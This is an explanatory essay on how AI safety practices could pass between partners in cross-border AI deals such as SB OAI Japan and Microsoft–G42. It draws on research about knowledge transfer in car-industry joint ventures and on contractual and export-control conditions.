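# How safety practices spread through international joint ventures in AI development

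## What is a cross-border AI partnership, and what safety practices could pass through it?

A cross-border AI partnership is an agreement between independent firms in different countries to develop, sell or run an AI system together. The firms may set up a *joint venture*, a company that they own and run together. One firm may instead buy a small stake in the other, license the other's model, or run that model in its own data centres. Firms mostly sign such deals to earn money or to get technology they lack. By working together, each firm could also learn the other's *safety practices*, the repeated activities a developer uses to try to prevent harm from an AI system, such as testing it before release, restricting who can use it or reporting incidents.

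Which safety practices can pass through a partnership depends largely on who controls the model. A model is a very large file of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, which are set by training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, copy it and change it. The most common way to change it is *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning can improve a model's Japanese, but it can also remove the original developer's safeguards. For any deal, it therefore helps to know who holds the weights, who can change the model, who decides on its release and who deals with the users.

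### Four forms of partnership

In a joint venture, control of the model depends on what the parent companies contribute. If they train a model together, the new company may own the weights and decide on release itself. If one parent contributes a finished model, that parent will usually retain the weights, keep changing the model and decide when to release new versions. The joint company then controls only the products it builds on the model, and it deals with the customers.

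In a minority investment, one firm buys less than half of another. The developer keeps the model weights and continues to change and release its models. The commercial terms may give the investor the right to resell the models, in which case it has its own users to look after. The terms can also include rights to the technology itself, as they did between Microsoft and OpenAI, although both companies are American, so theirs is not a cross-border case.

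Under a model licence, one firm (the *licensor*) grants another (the *licensee*) rights to use its technology. Some licensors hand over the weights. The licensee can then fine-tune the model, release its own version and serve its own users, and the licensor can restrain it only through the contract. An *open-weight* model is the extreme case, since anyone can download the weights and change them. Other licensors keep the weights and sell access, so they still control changes and releases. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the provider of a closed model can also restrict, degrade or end the service, and that even Meta's downloadable Llama has a licence forbidding most military uses. *Export controls*, the laws that restrict sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons, may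 block a transfer even when both firms agree to it.

Under a hosting agreement, a developer puts a working copy of its model's weights on another company's servers. The host normally has no right to alter the model, though it may let customers fine-tune copies. Before release, the developer has to decide to offer the model and the host has to decide to list it. The host is best placed to notice misuse because it has the customer accounts.

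### SB OAI Japan

SoftBank, the Japanese telecoms and investment group, and OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, launched SB OAI Japan on 5 November 2025. OpenAI owns half of it and C Holdings, a SoftBank holding company, owns the other half, so neither side can outvote the other on shares alone. SoftBank Corp., the telecoms operator, owns 51% of C Holdings, and SoftBank Group Corp., the investment company, owns 49% (SoftBank Group, 2025).

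The venture's main product is Crystal intelligence, which combines OpenAI's business products with the work of fitting them into a customer's existing systems. The partners planned to sell it only in Japan, from 2026, with SoftBank Corp. as the first user. In February 2026 they added Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). According to SoftBank's *Leveraging OpenAI's Enterprise AI Platform "Frontier"* (2026), engineers from the venture would work alongside each customer from design to daily operation.

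No public document on the venture mentions a transfer of model weights. OpenAI almost certainly keeps the weights, changes the models and decides on their release, while SB OAI Japan chooses what to build with them and deals with the customers.

In June 2026 the partners moved into cybersecurity with Patching as a Service (a *patch* is software that repairs a flaw). ABC News' *Japan's tech business SoftBank rolls out OpenAI 'patches' against cyberattacks* (2026) reported that SoftBank was aiming the service at the top 3,000 companies behind infrastructure such as airports, power systems and transport. The joint venture supplied OpenAI's technology, and SoftBank Corp. contributed what SoftBank Group called operational know-how.

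SoftBank Corp. had acquired some of that know-how by testing its own systems first. Its president, Junichi Miyakawa, told the launch audience that the company ran about 1,800 systems and had checked roughly 700, those whose source code it managed internally. SoftBank (2026) reported that the checks found 10,500 vulnerabilities, about 4,000 of which needed fixing quickly. All of these figures come from the seller, which presented them at a sales event.

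At first the service assessed and advised but did not apply the fixes, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank and OpenAI launch "Patching as a Service"* (2026). Within a month, on 14 July, SoftBank (2026) announced the full launch and offered to write the patches as well, test them in a simulated version of the customer's system and then install them, with a team of about 1,000 people across the two companies. According to Mynavi News' *SB OAI Japan、OpenAI技術で「侵入できるか」を診断* (2026), the venture added a check on 25 November in which it tries to get into a customer's system from the internet. The article notes that the check does not cover every route in or anything an attacker might do after getting in, and that a clean result does not guarantee that the system is secure.

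The service uses AI to protect customers' computers, whereas an AI safety practice, in the sense used here, protects people from harm that the AI itself might cause or help to cause. Most of this is therefore not a transfer of AI safety practices. The two do overlap, because a model that can find thousands of vulnerabilities for a defender could also find them for an attacker. Somebody has to decide who gets access to the model and what happens if it reaches a system that nobody asked it to test.

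The public documents contain very little about who has those duties. SoftBank Group and OpenAI assigned none of them in the launch release. The nearest thing to a safety commitment is in the February announcement, which lists "security and governance design" among the services for customers, but this concerns the customer's set-up rather than the model. OpenAI's undated page about the venture, *SB OAI Japan GK*, mentions safety once, in reference to enterprise systems. The partners do not state in any of these documents who tests a model before the venture uses it, who may refuse a customer, who reports an incident, or whether OpenAI's safety rules bind the venture's staff. The contract between the parent companies may settle all of this, but few of its terms appear in the releases.

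The documents describe a few operating steps. SB OAI Japan confirms the target with the customer by e-mail before an intrusion check, and it limits how often it sends requests to that target to avoid disrupting it. SoftBank tests patches before installing them. As described, these are real precautions, but the partners do not say whether OpenAI taught them to SoftBank or SoftBank's security staff would have insisted on them anyway.

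### Other deals, and one that does not exist yet

SoftBank also holds shares in OpenAI directly. Its last instalment, paid in October 2026, brought the stake to about 13%, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). Hitachi, another large Japanese group, made a looser arrangement with OpenAI. In June, Computer Weekly's *OpenAI deepens Japan footprint with Hitachi deal* (2026) reported that it covers early access to OpenAI's newest models and the use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, on ageing critical systems.

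| Partners | Form | What changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank (Japan) and OpenAI (US) | Minority investment | $64.6 billion in total for about 13% of OpenAI, as Observer reported in November 2026 |
| Hitachi (Japan) and OpenAI (US) | Access agreement, closest to a licence | Use of Codex and early access to new models, as Computer Weekly reported in June 2026 |
| Microsoft (US) and G42 (United Arab Emirates) | Minority investment with commercial terms | Capital and cloud services for G42, with security conditions attached |
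| Zhipu (China) and Amazon (US) | Hosting of an open-weight model | A Zhipu model that customers can run on Amazon's cloud |

In all these deals, at least one partner already had its own model or platform. Abecassis and colleagues instead want the governments of mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", to build frontier models together. Their November 2025 memo, whose lead drafter works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that countries can share the cost of training a model because that cost is the same however many people later use it. The memo projects that the hardware for a leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion by 2028, more than most such countries would spend alone. It cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus, the European aircraft maker, as precedents.

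The memo compares its plan with importing closed models, adopting open ones and backing national champions, and rates only its own plan well on all three of competitiveness, sovereignty and cost. A sceptic will want more evidence than a table drawn up by the plan's advocates. Some of the inputs are also weaker than they look. The memo counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties to countries other than the US and China, but that figure includes people who come from those countries and now work elsewhere, and who would have to be persuaded to move. If governments did build the proposed developer, its members would presumably govern the model together. They would also have to agree on safety practices from the start, because there would be no senior partner whose practices they could adopt.

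### Norms, evaluation methods and engineering practices

Some safety practices are easier to pass between partners than others. *Codified knowledge* is knowledge that someone can write down and send, such as a test script or a checklist. *Tacit knowledge* is the skill and judgement that people pick up by working with those who already have it. Most safety practices involve both.

Norms are rules about what a developer must not do. One example is a rule against releasing a model that has reached a *capability threshold*, a stated level of dangerous ability, until further safeguards are in place. Developers publish such rules in a *frontier safety framework*, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A partner could copy the text in an afternoon. Very little of the knowledge involved is tacit, apart from the judgement that a particular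 safeguard is good enough.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a developer that wants to know whether its model could carry out a cyberattack might have the model attack a practice network and record how far it gets. The developer can easily send the network and the scoring script to a partner, because both are files. But perhaps half of the method is tacit, including the ability to interpret a failure, and that is harder to share. The model may have failed because the task was beyond it, or because the tester wrote poor instructions or stopped the run too early. A tester who can't tell these apart will declare some dangerous models safe.

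Engineering practices concern how a firm builds and operates its systems. One example is SoftBank's rule of trying out patches in a simulated system. The steps would fit on a single page, but it is hard to make the simulation close enough to the real system that a bad patch fails in the simulation first. People learn to do that mainly by running such systems and watching them break, so most of this practice is probably tacit. The proportions are guesses, though their order is more certain than the amounts.

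If the order is right, the form of a partnership limits what it can pass on. A licensor can attach a norm to its contract and a test script to its download. Passing on judgement requires contact between people, and a joint venture offers more of that than a licence does. Staff of SB OAI Japan, for instance, entered and won OpenAI's programming contest in Tokyo in April 2026. SoftBank headed its account of the win *AI-Coded, Human-Verified* (2026). That is a sound engineering rule, but a headline about a contest is weak evidence that anyone follows it in everyday work.

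### When has a practice passed across?

A firm has adopted a practice *on paper* when it has announced it or written it into policy, but there is no evidence that the practice governs decisions. It has adopted the practice *in practice* when staff carry it out and it changes what the firm does, even when that costs money. On the public evidence, SoftBank's promise to test patches before installing them is adoption on paper. A record of patches that failed the test, and of customers who had to wait as a result, would show adoption in practice.

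Whether a firm gets that far depends partly on its *absorptive capacity*, its ability to understand and use outside knowledge. This ability depends on what its staff already know. A list of 4,000 urgent vulnerabilities is of little use to a company whose engineers no longer understand their own software. Absorptive capacity is hard to judge from outside. For example, SoftBank's group had created about 2.5 million custom versions of ChatGPT by the time the venture launched, which shows that the group used ChatGPT heavily but doesn't show much about its staff's skill.

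*Persistence* is whether the practice continues after the partner that brought it leaves or loses influence. SB OAI Japan is about a year old and still has both parent companies, so it can't yet show whether its practices will persist. If OpenAI withdrew, SoftBank could keep using its simulated test systems, but it would need another model to find the flaws.

Even a practice that staff keep following may not have come from the partner. Two firms' practices can become similar because one firm taught the other, or because both responded to the same regulator, summit or customer. Microsoft and G42 both signed the safety commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, so a similarity between their policies might come from those commitments rather than their deal. Firms may also choose partners that are already similar to them.

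SoftBank shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In July 2026, a month after it unveiled the service with OpenAI, it planned a new office for cyber defence. OpenAI's influence is one plausible reason, but a telecoms company might well have opened such an office without an American partner, because Japan was under heavy cyberattack at the time. Mynavi News cites a preliminary official count of about 260 million people, counting repeat cases, affected by actual or possible leaks of personal data through unauthorised access between April and mid-October.

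Timing helps a little in tracing a practice to a partnership, since a practice that predates the deal cannot have come from it. Copied quirks are stronger evidence, because a shared regulator is unlikely to explain why a firm uses its partner's odd threshold or repeats a mistake in its partner's test script. The best evidence is a comparison with similar firms that faced the same pressures without the same partner. This could be possible in Japan, where SoftBank has a joint venture with OpenAI, Hitachi has only an access agreement, and other large companies have neither. If all of them took up the same precautions in the same year, the joint venture would explain little of the change. The comparison requires knowing what each company did before its deal, which companies seldom publish.

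## How do working practices pass from one partner to another?

Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how working practices pass between car makers, using good data such as defects and hours of labour per car. Nobody has comparable data for AI developers, so the evidence on how practices pass between partners comes mostly from factories, along with a few surveys of large companies.

### The routes

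The easiest way to pass on a practice is to send a document or a tool, such as a manual, a checklist or software for running evaluations. The receiving firm can start using it the same day. However, this method only passes on knowledge that has been written down or built into a tool. A manual lists the steps but usually leaves out whatever its writers do without noticing, and a reader who gets stuck has nobody to ask.

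Training lets the receiving partner's staff ask questions, and an instructor can watch them make mistakes and correct them, so some tacit knowledge passes as well. Soviet engineers trained Chinese staff in this way at the steel plants they helped to build in the 1950s. But training often fails after the course ends, because trainees return to the same equipment, boss and bonus scheme, and a few months later are doing the job the old way.

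Under a *secondment*, a firm lends an employee to its partner for months or years and keeps paying the salary. The employee works beside the partner's staff, and both sides can pick up judgement that nobody would think to teach in a course, such as when to stop a job or how much bad news a manager will tolerate. People can learn in much the same way on joint project teams. Both methods are slow and expensive, and only a few people can take part at a time. A seconded employee may also return to colleagues who have no use for what he or she has learned.

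Suppliers can carry a practice between two partners even if neither partner intends it. If a foreign car maker insists on better gearboxes, its supplier has to improve how it makes them, and the local partner can then buy the better ones too. But the local partner doesn't learn to make them itself. In AI, a contractor that tests models for both firms might play a similar role, and the firms would get competent tests without learning to run their own.

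Finally, practices spread when employees leave one partner to work for the other. These employees bring their tacit knowledge with them and, unlike seconded staff, they stay. But neither partner can control who moves or where, and an engineer may just as easily leave for a competitor. Confidentiality agreements also limit what new recruits may share. Some practices depend on the whole team. For example, an engineer who knows how to run a good incident review can't do so if colleagues expect to be blamed.

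### What Toyota taught at NUMMI

General Motors (GM) closed its assembly plant in Fremont, California, in 1982, after years of strikes, absenteeism and badly built cars. In 1983 it set up a joint venture with Toyota, New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI). Toyota wanted to see whether it could make cars in the United States with American workers, while GM wanted a good small car and a close look at Toyota's methods. NUMMI began building cars in December 1984 in what MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cultural Transformation at NUMMI* calls the shell of the old plant. Toyota ran the factory. Most of the workers had worked there under GM, and they kept their union.

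Toyota taught the employees its production system. They worked in small teams, each with a leader, and helped write the standard steps for their own jobs. Parts arrived shortly before the workers needed them, so they could spot a bad batch before thousands more faulty parts had been made. Any worker who saw a problem could pull an *andon cord* to summon the team leader. If the two of them couldn't fix the problem in time, the line stopped. In most American plants of the period, a worker who stopped the line risked getting into trouble.

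Toyota relied mainly on training and joint work. It sent several hundred of the new plant's team and group leaders to its Takaoka factory in Japan, where they worked on the line beside experienced staff for a few weeks. Japanese trainers then came to California and stayed through the start of production.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared NUMMI with Takaoka and with GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. Womack, Jones and Roos published the results in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990). The figures are for 1986 and 1987. The researchers adjusted the hours because the plants did not all do the same amount of work on each car.

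| | GM, Framingham | Toyota, Takaoka | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly hours per car | 31 | 16 | 19 |
| Assembly defects per 100 cars | about 130 | 45 | 45 |
| Average stock of parts | 2 weeks | 2 hours | 2 days |

Within about three years of opening, NUMMI had matched Takaoka on defects and closed four-fifths of the gap in hours between Framingham and Takaoka. Once Californians were getting similar results, it was hard to maintain that Toyota's success came from Japanese culture, as many people in Detroit had believed. But the table compares only three plants. Framingham was old and far from GM's best, and NUMMI had new managers and a new car as well as new methods, so the table can't show how much of the difference came from Toyota's teaching.

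The table also measures productivity and quality rather than safety. A plant can do well on both and still injure its workers. In 1993 California's workplace safety regulator cited NUMMI for neglecting ergonomics when the plant introduced a new model, an episode that Adler, Goldoftas and Levine examined in 1997.

### Why GM struggled to copy it

GM owned half of NUMMI and had its own managers there. Academics and business journalists had also described Toyota's methods at length (Helper and Henderson, 2016). GM still failed for years to get similar results in its other plants.

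Helper and Henderson offer two explanations. The first is that GM had been successful for so long that its senior managers were slow to accept that they had anything to learn. The second concerns *relational contracts*, informal understandings that neither side could enforce in court. A worker will suggest a faster way to do a job only if he trusts the company not to respond by cutting the job. Toyota had built that kind of trust with its workers and suppliers. GM had treated both as interchangeable for decades, and it could not get that trust from a manual.

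*Knowledge Transfer and International Joint Ventures* (Inkpen, 2008) describes GM's early attempts to copy individual tools from NUMMI into its own plants, such as andon cords and devices that prevent assembly errors. The tools didn't work because those plants lacked the teams they depended on. An andon cord is of little use if nobody comes when a worker pulls it, or if the person who comes blames the worker for stopping the line.

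The first GM managers to return from NUMMI fared little better. They became what Inkpen calls "itinerants", isolated advisers who had no shared language with their colleagues. After two years at NUMMI, a manager might return convinced that workers should be able to stop the line, only to join colleagues who had spent their careers trying to keep it moving.

Some working practices are hard to learn without doing the work. Jamie Hresko, an experienced GM manager, spent several weeks as an ordinary operator on the NUMMI assembly line, and *New United Motors Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI)* (O'Reilly, 1998) uses his experience to explain how the plant ran. He could find out what happened after a worker pulled the cord to report a problem, which a visitor could not learn just by seeing the cord on a tour.

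GM did eventually learn from Toyota. *Learning through alliances* (Inkpen, 2005) reports that GM's quality and productivity improved steadily relative to its main rivals, and that knowledge passed from Toyota to NUMMI and on to GM was a key factor. Inkpen's main explanation, in his 2008 research note, is that GM became systematic about learning. It ran a liaison office at NUMMI, organised visits and planned its managers' postings there. He also credits trial and error, since GM needed some failures before it knew what returning managers required. One success came at Eisenach, in eastern Germany, where GM opened a plant in 1992 with the help of managers who had worked in its joint ventures with Japanese firms. They arrived as a group, and the new plant had few established practices for them to change.

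This is a case study of one company, and GM's results had other causes. MIT Sloan Management Review attributed the 1993 recovery of American car makers partly to exchange rates and partly to the inclusion of Japanese-owned plants in the American figures, though it also credited learning from Japan. GM also learned very slowly. It was still absorbing the lessons of NUMMI in the 1990s, while Toyota, which had joined to learn about American workers, opened its own large plant in Kentucky in 1988. GM went bankrupt and left the venture in 2009, and Toyota ended production at NUMMI in April 2010.

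### Ignorance or unwillingness?

GM's difficulty was largely internal, since it had the methods in California and needed them in Michigan. Managers tend to blame such failures on motivation, believing that one division won't share and the other won't use anything it didn't invent. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) tested that belief by surveying eight large companies, including AT&T Paradyne, Chevron and Rank Xerox. He collected 271 questionnaires about 122 attempts to move 38 practices between units. For each attempt, he sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit meant to receive it and a third party.

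The questionnaires measured how much trouble each transfer had caused and how strongly nine possible barriers were present. Szulanski then used *canonical correlation*, a method that weights the barriers and the measures of trouble so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was 0.87, and barriers with larger weights contributed more to it.

The receiver's lack of absorptive capacity had the largest weight, 0.53. Causal ambiguity, which means that people can't tell exactly why a practice works, came next at 0.34, followed by a distant or laborious relationship between the two units at 0.33. The receiver's lack of motivation had a weight of only 0.18, and the source's lack of motivation 0.05. On these figures, the receiving units mostly failed because they did not know how to take over the practice, and rewarding them for trying harder would have done little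 good.

Contrary to expectations, receiving units that were poor at retaining new routines reported less trouble (a weight of −0.25). Szulanski suggests that a unit with well-established routines first has to unlearn them, and he studied all of the transfers early, four to eight months after first use. The unlearning explanation fits GM, which had some of the best-established routines in the industry.

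The ranking deserves some caution. Because of missing answers, the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires, although the same three barriers ranked highest in a second analysis with 142. The survey mostly missed transfers that the companies had abandoned, and those may be the ones where nobody wanted to cooperate. People may also find it easier to report that they lacked knowledge than that they lacked motivation, though asking three parties about each transfer reduces this problem. Above all, both units in every transfer belonged to the same company. Independent partners have more to lose by sharing, so motivation probably matters more between them than it did here. The knowledge barriers would presumably remain even if both partners were eager.

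### What Chinese car makers picked up from their partners

For decades, China let foreign companies build cars there only through joint ventures with Chinese firms. A 1994 policy capped the foreign share at 50%, and the government lifted the cap in 2022. Many of the Chinese partners also made their own cars. Brilliance, for example, built BMWs in a joint venture with BMW and built its own models separately. If practices pass between partners, Brilliance's own cars should gradually improve in the areas where BMWs are strong.

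Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2024), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, looked for that pattern in surveys of car owners from 2001 to 2014. The market research firm J.D. Power had asked about faults in the first months of ownership and satisfaction with the car, which gave 19 measures of quality, such as engine, seats and fuel economy. An earlier version of the study covered 23 joint ventures, 12 Chinese firms with a foreign partner, and 7 Chinese firms without one, according to SCCEI's *How Much Do China's Joint Venture Requirements Promote Knowledge Transfers*, a research brief from Stanford University.

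The Chinese partners were all state-owned and differed from other Chinese firms in other ways, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. Bai and colleagues removed each model's overall quality from its scores, along with what was normal for that type of car in that year. This left each model's relative strengths and weaknesses. They paired every Chinese model with every joint-venture model on sale in the same year, which gave 13,946 pairs. In 723 of these, the Chinese firm was a partner in the joint venture.

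Partners' cars resembled each other. If a joint-venture model scored one standard deviation higher on some measure, the Chinese partner's own models of the same type scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese models did. This resemblance was about 17% as strong as that between two models of the same type from a single joint venture, so the partners picked up a modest share of the foreign firm's strengths.

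The ages of the car ventures suggest that the resemblance did not arise because foreign firms chose partners who were already like them. Foreign investors are often selective, and *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer*, a set of slides on joint ventures across Chinese industry, lists size, productivity and government connections among the things they look for. But many of the car ventures dated from the 1980s and 1990s, when the Chinese partners had made almost no passenger cars and had no strengths to match. The resemblance appeared in those older ventures and not in the ones formed after 2000. It was clearest after more than ten years of partnership, and Bai and colleagues could not detect it in ventures less than five years old. If AI ventures follow the same pattern, they are unlikely to show results by their second year.

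Bai, Barwick and colleagues expressed the effect in defects by starting from the gap between the Chinese partners' cars in 2001 (498 defects per 100 cars) and the joint ventures' average over the period (179). Multiplying that gap of 319 by 0.098 gives about 31 defects. The partners' cars improved by 375 defects over those years, so the joint ventures account for about 8.3% of the improvement. The published version (2025) kept this figure. The calculation assumes that overall quality passes between partners at the same rate as relative strengths do, which the data can't confirm. It also leaves out any benefit that all Chinese firms gained from having foreign car makers in the country. A joint venture was clearly not the only way to improve, since firms without a partner cut their defects from 348 to 133 per 100 cars.

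The car data also suggest how the knowledge spread. Formal sales of technology hardly mattered, since only 27 of the 10,626 patent transfers and licences in the Chinese car industry came from a joint venture. Job changes mattered more. Using the LinkedIn profiles of 52,898 people, Bai and colleagues found that 27.2% of those who left a joint venture for a Chinese car maker went to the venture's own partner, whereas 9.3% would have done so if they had moved at random. They attribute 34% of the knowledge passed between partners to these workers and 14% to shared suppliers.

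Those percentages are rough. People did not change jobs at random, so the figures don't establish that the movers caused the resemblance, and LinkedIn covers only some of the workforce. The estimates have also changed considerably. The Stanford brief put the workers' share at up to 54% and the suppliers' share at up to 65%. It seems safe to say that workers and suppliers both contributed something and that patents contributed almost nothing. In the 2024 figures, about half of the resemblance still has no measured route, so joint work and visits to each other's plants could account for much of it.

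### When a partner has no reason to improve

Howell (2018), in *Joint ventures and technology adoption*, studied the same industry and concluded that the joint venture policy had backfired. China had introduced fuel economy standards, which car makers could meet by adopting better technology or by making worse cars, for instance with weaker engines. Howell found that firms with joint ventures responded by lowering the quality and price of their own cars relative to firms without joint ventures.

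Her explanation is *cannibalisation*, which happens when a firm's new product takes sales from another product the firm profits from. Suppose a Chinese company earns $1,000 from each car its joint venture sells and $600 from each car of its own. If it improves its own car and a buyer chooses that car over the joint venture's, the company loses $400. A rival without a joint venture would gain $600. Dustmann and Zhang (2025) report a similar effect in electric cars, where cannibalisation discouraged established Chinese firms from making high-quality models, and newcomers made better ones.

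The two findings are compatible. Bai and colleagues removed overall quality from their data to study relative strengths, while Howell studied how overall quality changed when a new rule made cars more expensive to improve. A Chinese firm could learn so much about engines from its German partner that the engine became the best part of its own cars, and still decide against spending much on those cars because the joint venture had removed some of its incentive to improve them.

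Bai and colleagues used a household survey to check whether the same buyers considered both partners' cars, and found that they did so no more often than chance would suggest. This may mean that cannibalisation is weak, since buyers rarely choose between the two. But the survey would show the same pattern if a firm kept its own cars cheap and plain enough to attract different buyers, so as not to take sales from its joint venture.

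The incentive problem could easily arise in AI. A company that makes its money by selling a partner's model can leave the testing to the partner, so it has little commercial reason to build a strong safety team of its own, even if its staff have learned how.

### Adopting a practice without believing in it

Kostova (1999), in *Transnational transfer of strategic organizational practices*, argued that a transfer succeeds only when the practice becomes institutionalised in the receiving unit, meaning that staff both carry it out and value it. Staff can carry out a practice without valuing it, as may happen when a receiver with little interest in the practice adopts it to keep its partner happy.

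Kostova and Roth (2002), in *Adoption of an organizational practice by subsidiaries of multinational corporations*, studied a quality management programme at about a hundred subsidiaries of one American multinational, spread over ten countries. Their survey measured separately how far staff did what the programme required (*implementation*) and how far they believed in it (*internalisation*). Adoption varied with conditions in the host country, such as whether people there generally understood and respected quality management. It also varied with the subsidiary's relations with its parent, including how far it trusted the parent and felt part of the same company.

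In some subsidiaries, staff did much of what the programme required without believing in it, which Kostova and Roth call *ceremonial* adoption. People fill in the forms and attend the meetings, but they haven't adopted the programme in practice if no decisions change as a result. For example, an AI company might run every safety test its partner asks for but commit to a launch date before seeing the results.

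The study covered a single company and relied on employees' self-reports, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. A parent can also give its subsidiaries orders, which a partner in an equally owned joint venture usually can't do. Orders may lead to more adoption for show, since a subsidiary that depends on headquarters for its budget has good reason to look obedient. But a partner that pays most of the bills, or supplies the only model, could have a similar effect.

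### Learning from accidents that do not happen

Ceremonial adoption is hard to hide in a car plant. If staff follow a practice only for show, the cars have more defects, which managers can count the same day. This feedback also helps sincere but inexperienced staff. Szulanski describes a *ramp-up* stage, in which the receiver uses a new practice badly at first and improves by fixing whatever goes wrong. NUMMI's workers built thousands of cars in their first months and could learn from each one.

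A safety practice succeeds when no accident happens, but most of the time none would have happened anyway. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, and a practice learned from its partner halves this to 1%. The company has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without an accident if it ignores the practice, and a 90% chance if it follows it. So the company can learn almost nothing from ten years without an accident about whether the practice works, or whether its staff are doing it properly.

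The drawbacks of safety practices are easy to see, because tests delay releases and access rules turn away paying customers. When a manager asks what a practice achieves, the people whose jobs depend on it will describe events that did not occur. This is an extreme case of Szulanski's causal ambiguity. He also tested whether a practice was harder to transfer if it lacked a record of past success, and found that the lack of a record mattered little (a weight of 0.09). But the companies in his survey were passing on practices they already considered their best, so his result is weak evidence about practices whose benefits nobody can observe.

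Companies can get some feedback without waiting for a disaster by counting near misses or hiring people to attack the system. But somebody has to recognise a near miss as one. A new employee may see a model do something odd in a test, note that no harm resulted and move on, where a colleague with ten years' experience would have stopped the release. A receiving company that never learned this judgement from its partner may not find out for years that its staff lack it.

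## Can a contract make a partner adopt safety practices?

A partner that doesn't want to learn a safety practice may still follow it if a contract requires it and a breach is expensive. In 2024, Microsoft signed such a contract with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that runs data centres, sells cloud services and trains its own AI models. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls the group, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, took a seat on G42's board.

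G42 had good reasons to accept conditions. It wanted American chips and models, and some politicians in Washington feared that either might reach China through the UAE. Talal Al Kaissi, who then handled partnerships for G42's AI work, told Reuters the group had made a commercial decision to work with US companies and knew it would have to meet their requirements.

### The assurance agreement

Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is a contract between two private companies, which drafted it in consultation with both governments. Each company gives security assurances to its home government. Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, which carried a Reuters interview with Smith from May 2024, reported that the US and the UAE had no direct agreement on transferring sensitive technology. The US Commerce Department could still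 refuse export licences. Smith called the arrangements with the department "informal" and said one could tell pretty clearly whether the Secretary of Commerce approved of something.

Microsoft (2025) later listed the areas in which the agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards: cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection and responsible AI, and checks on who their customers are. According to the Reuters interview, G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese firms train AI models with it. G42 also has to comply with US regulations as they evolve, so a new American rule can become a duty under the contract without renegotiation.

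If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, where a private tribunal makes a binding ruling in place of a court. Microsoft therefore does not have to sue a state-backed group in the UAE's own courts. Microsoft told Reuters that it could seize G42's assets in many countries, which is plausible because courts in most of the world enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 convention.

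Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders do not know how large the penalties are, which breaches trigger them, who checks for breaches or what the clause on responsible AI requires. An auditor can compare a data centre's locks and passwords with detailed American standards. But in 2024 no federal law specified which safety tests an AI model had to pass, so a promise to "meet or exceed" US standards may have required very little model testing.

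Some members of Congress doubted the safeguards. Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House foreign affairs committee, complained in May 2024 that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing. Microsoft says that it consulted members and staff of both parties itself while drafting the agreement, and changed the text in response.

### What a penalty can enforce

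A penalty deters a breach only if somebody can detect and prove the breach. Suppose skipping a proper safety test saves a company $2 million, and its partner has a one in twenty chance of finding out. The penalty would have to exceed $40 million to make skipping the test unprofitable. The chance of detection varies widely between practices. Selling computing time to a banned customer leaves invoices and server logs, but testing a model half-heartedly may produce a report that an arbitrator would struggle to distinguish from a good one.

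Microsoft also has reasons not to penalize G42 heavily. It owns part of G42, sells its cloud services through the group and expects to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. A heavy penalty would reduce the value of its stake and annoy the UAE government, whose goodwill it needs.

Microsoft could more easily withhold the next thing G42 wants. Smith told Reuters that a second phase of the deal might include the export of model weights, but gave no firm date. Nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running, and one option Microsoft considered was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre with restricted access. Such a barrier protects the weights even if G42's staff see no point in it.

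The agreement also brings staff from the two companies together. By September 2024, a joint compliance committee was meeting quarterly and the two teams were reviewing progress weekly, according to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024). Through regular meetings, staff can pass on judgement that a contract cannot convey, but Microsoft does not say whether the teams discuss model evaluations or mostly customer lists and the move of G42's systems to Microsoft's cloud.

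### Conditions on chips

The US government has more power over G42 than Microsoft does, because it decides whether advanced American chips may go to the UAE. Microsoft says it obtained its early licences largely because it met strict cybersecurity and national security conditions. In September 2025 the Commerce Department approved shipments of more chips to Microsoft's data centres in the UAE, equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s, with updated safeguards.

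Two months later G42 got its own approval. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) added that the department's export bureau would monitor compliance. The department does not seem to have published the requirements, since the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) still urged it to do so in January.

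In July 2026 the department went further and let G42 and its cloud company, Core42, receive advanced chips without a licence (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). The permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department acts sooner. If the two companies have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. The department will judge applications on US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with export rules and its record of doing so. The published terms do not mention model evaluations or a safety framework.

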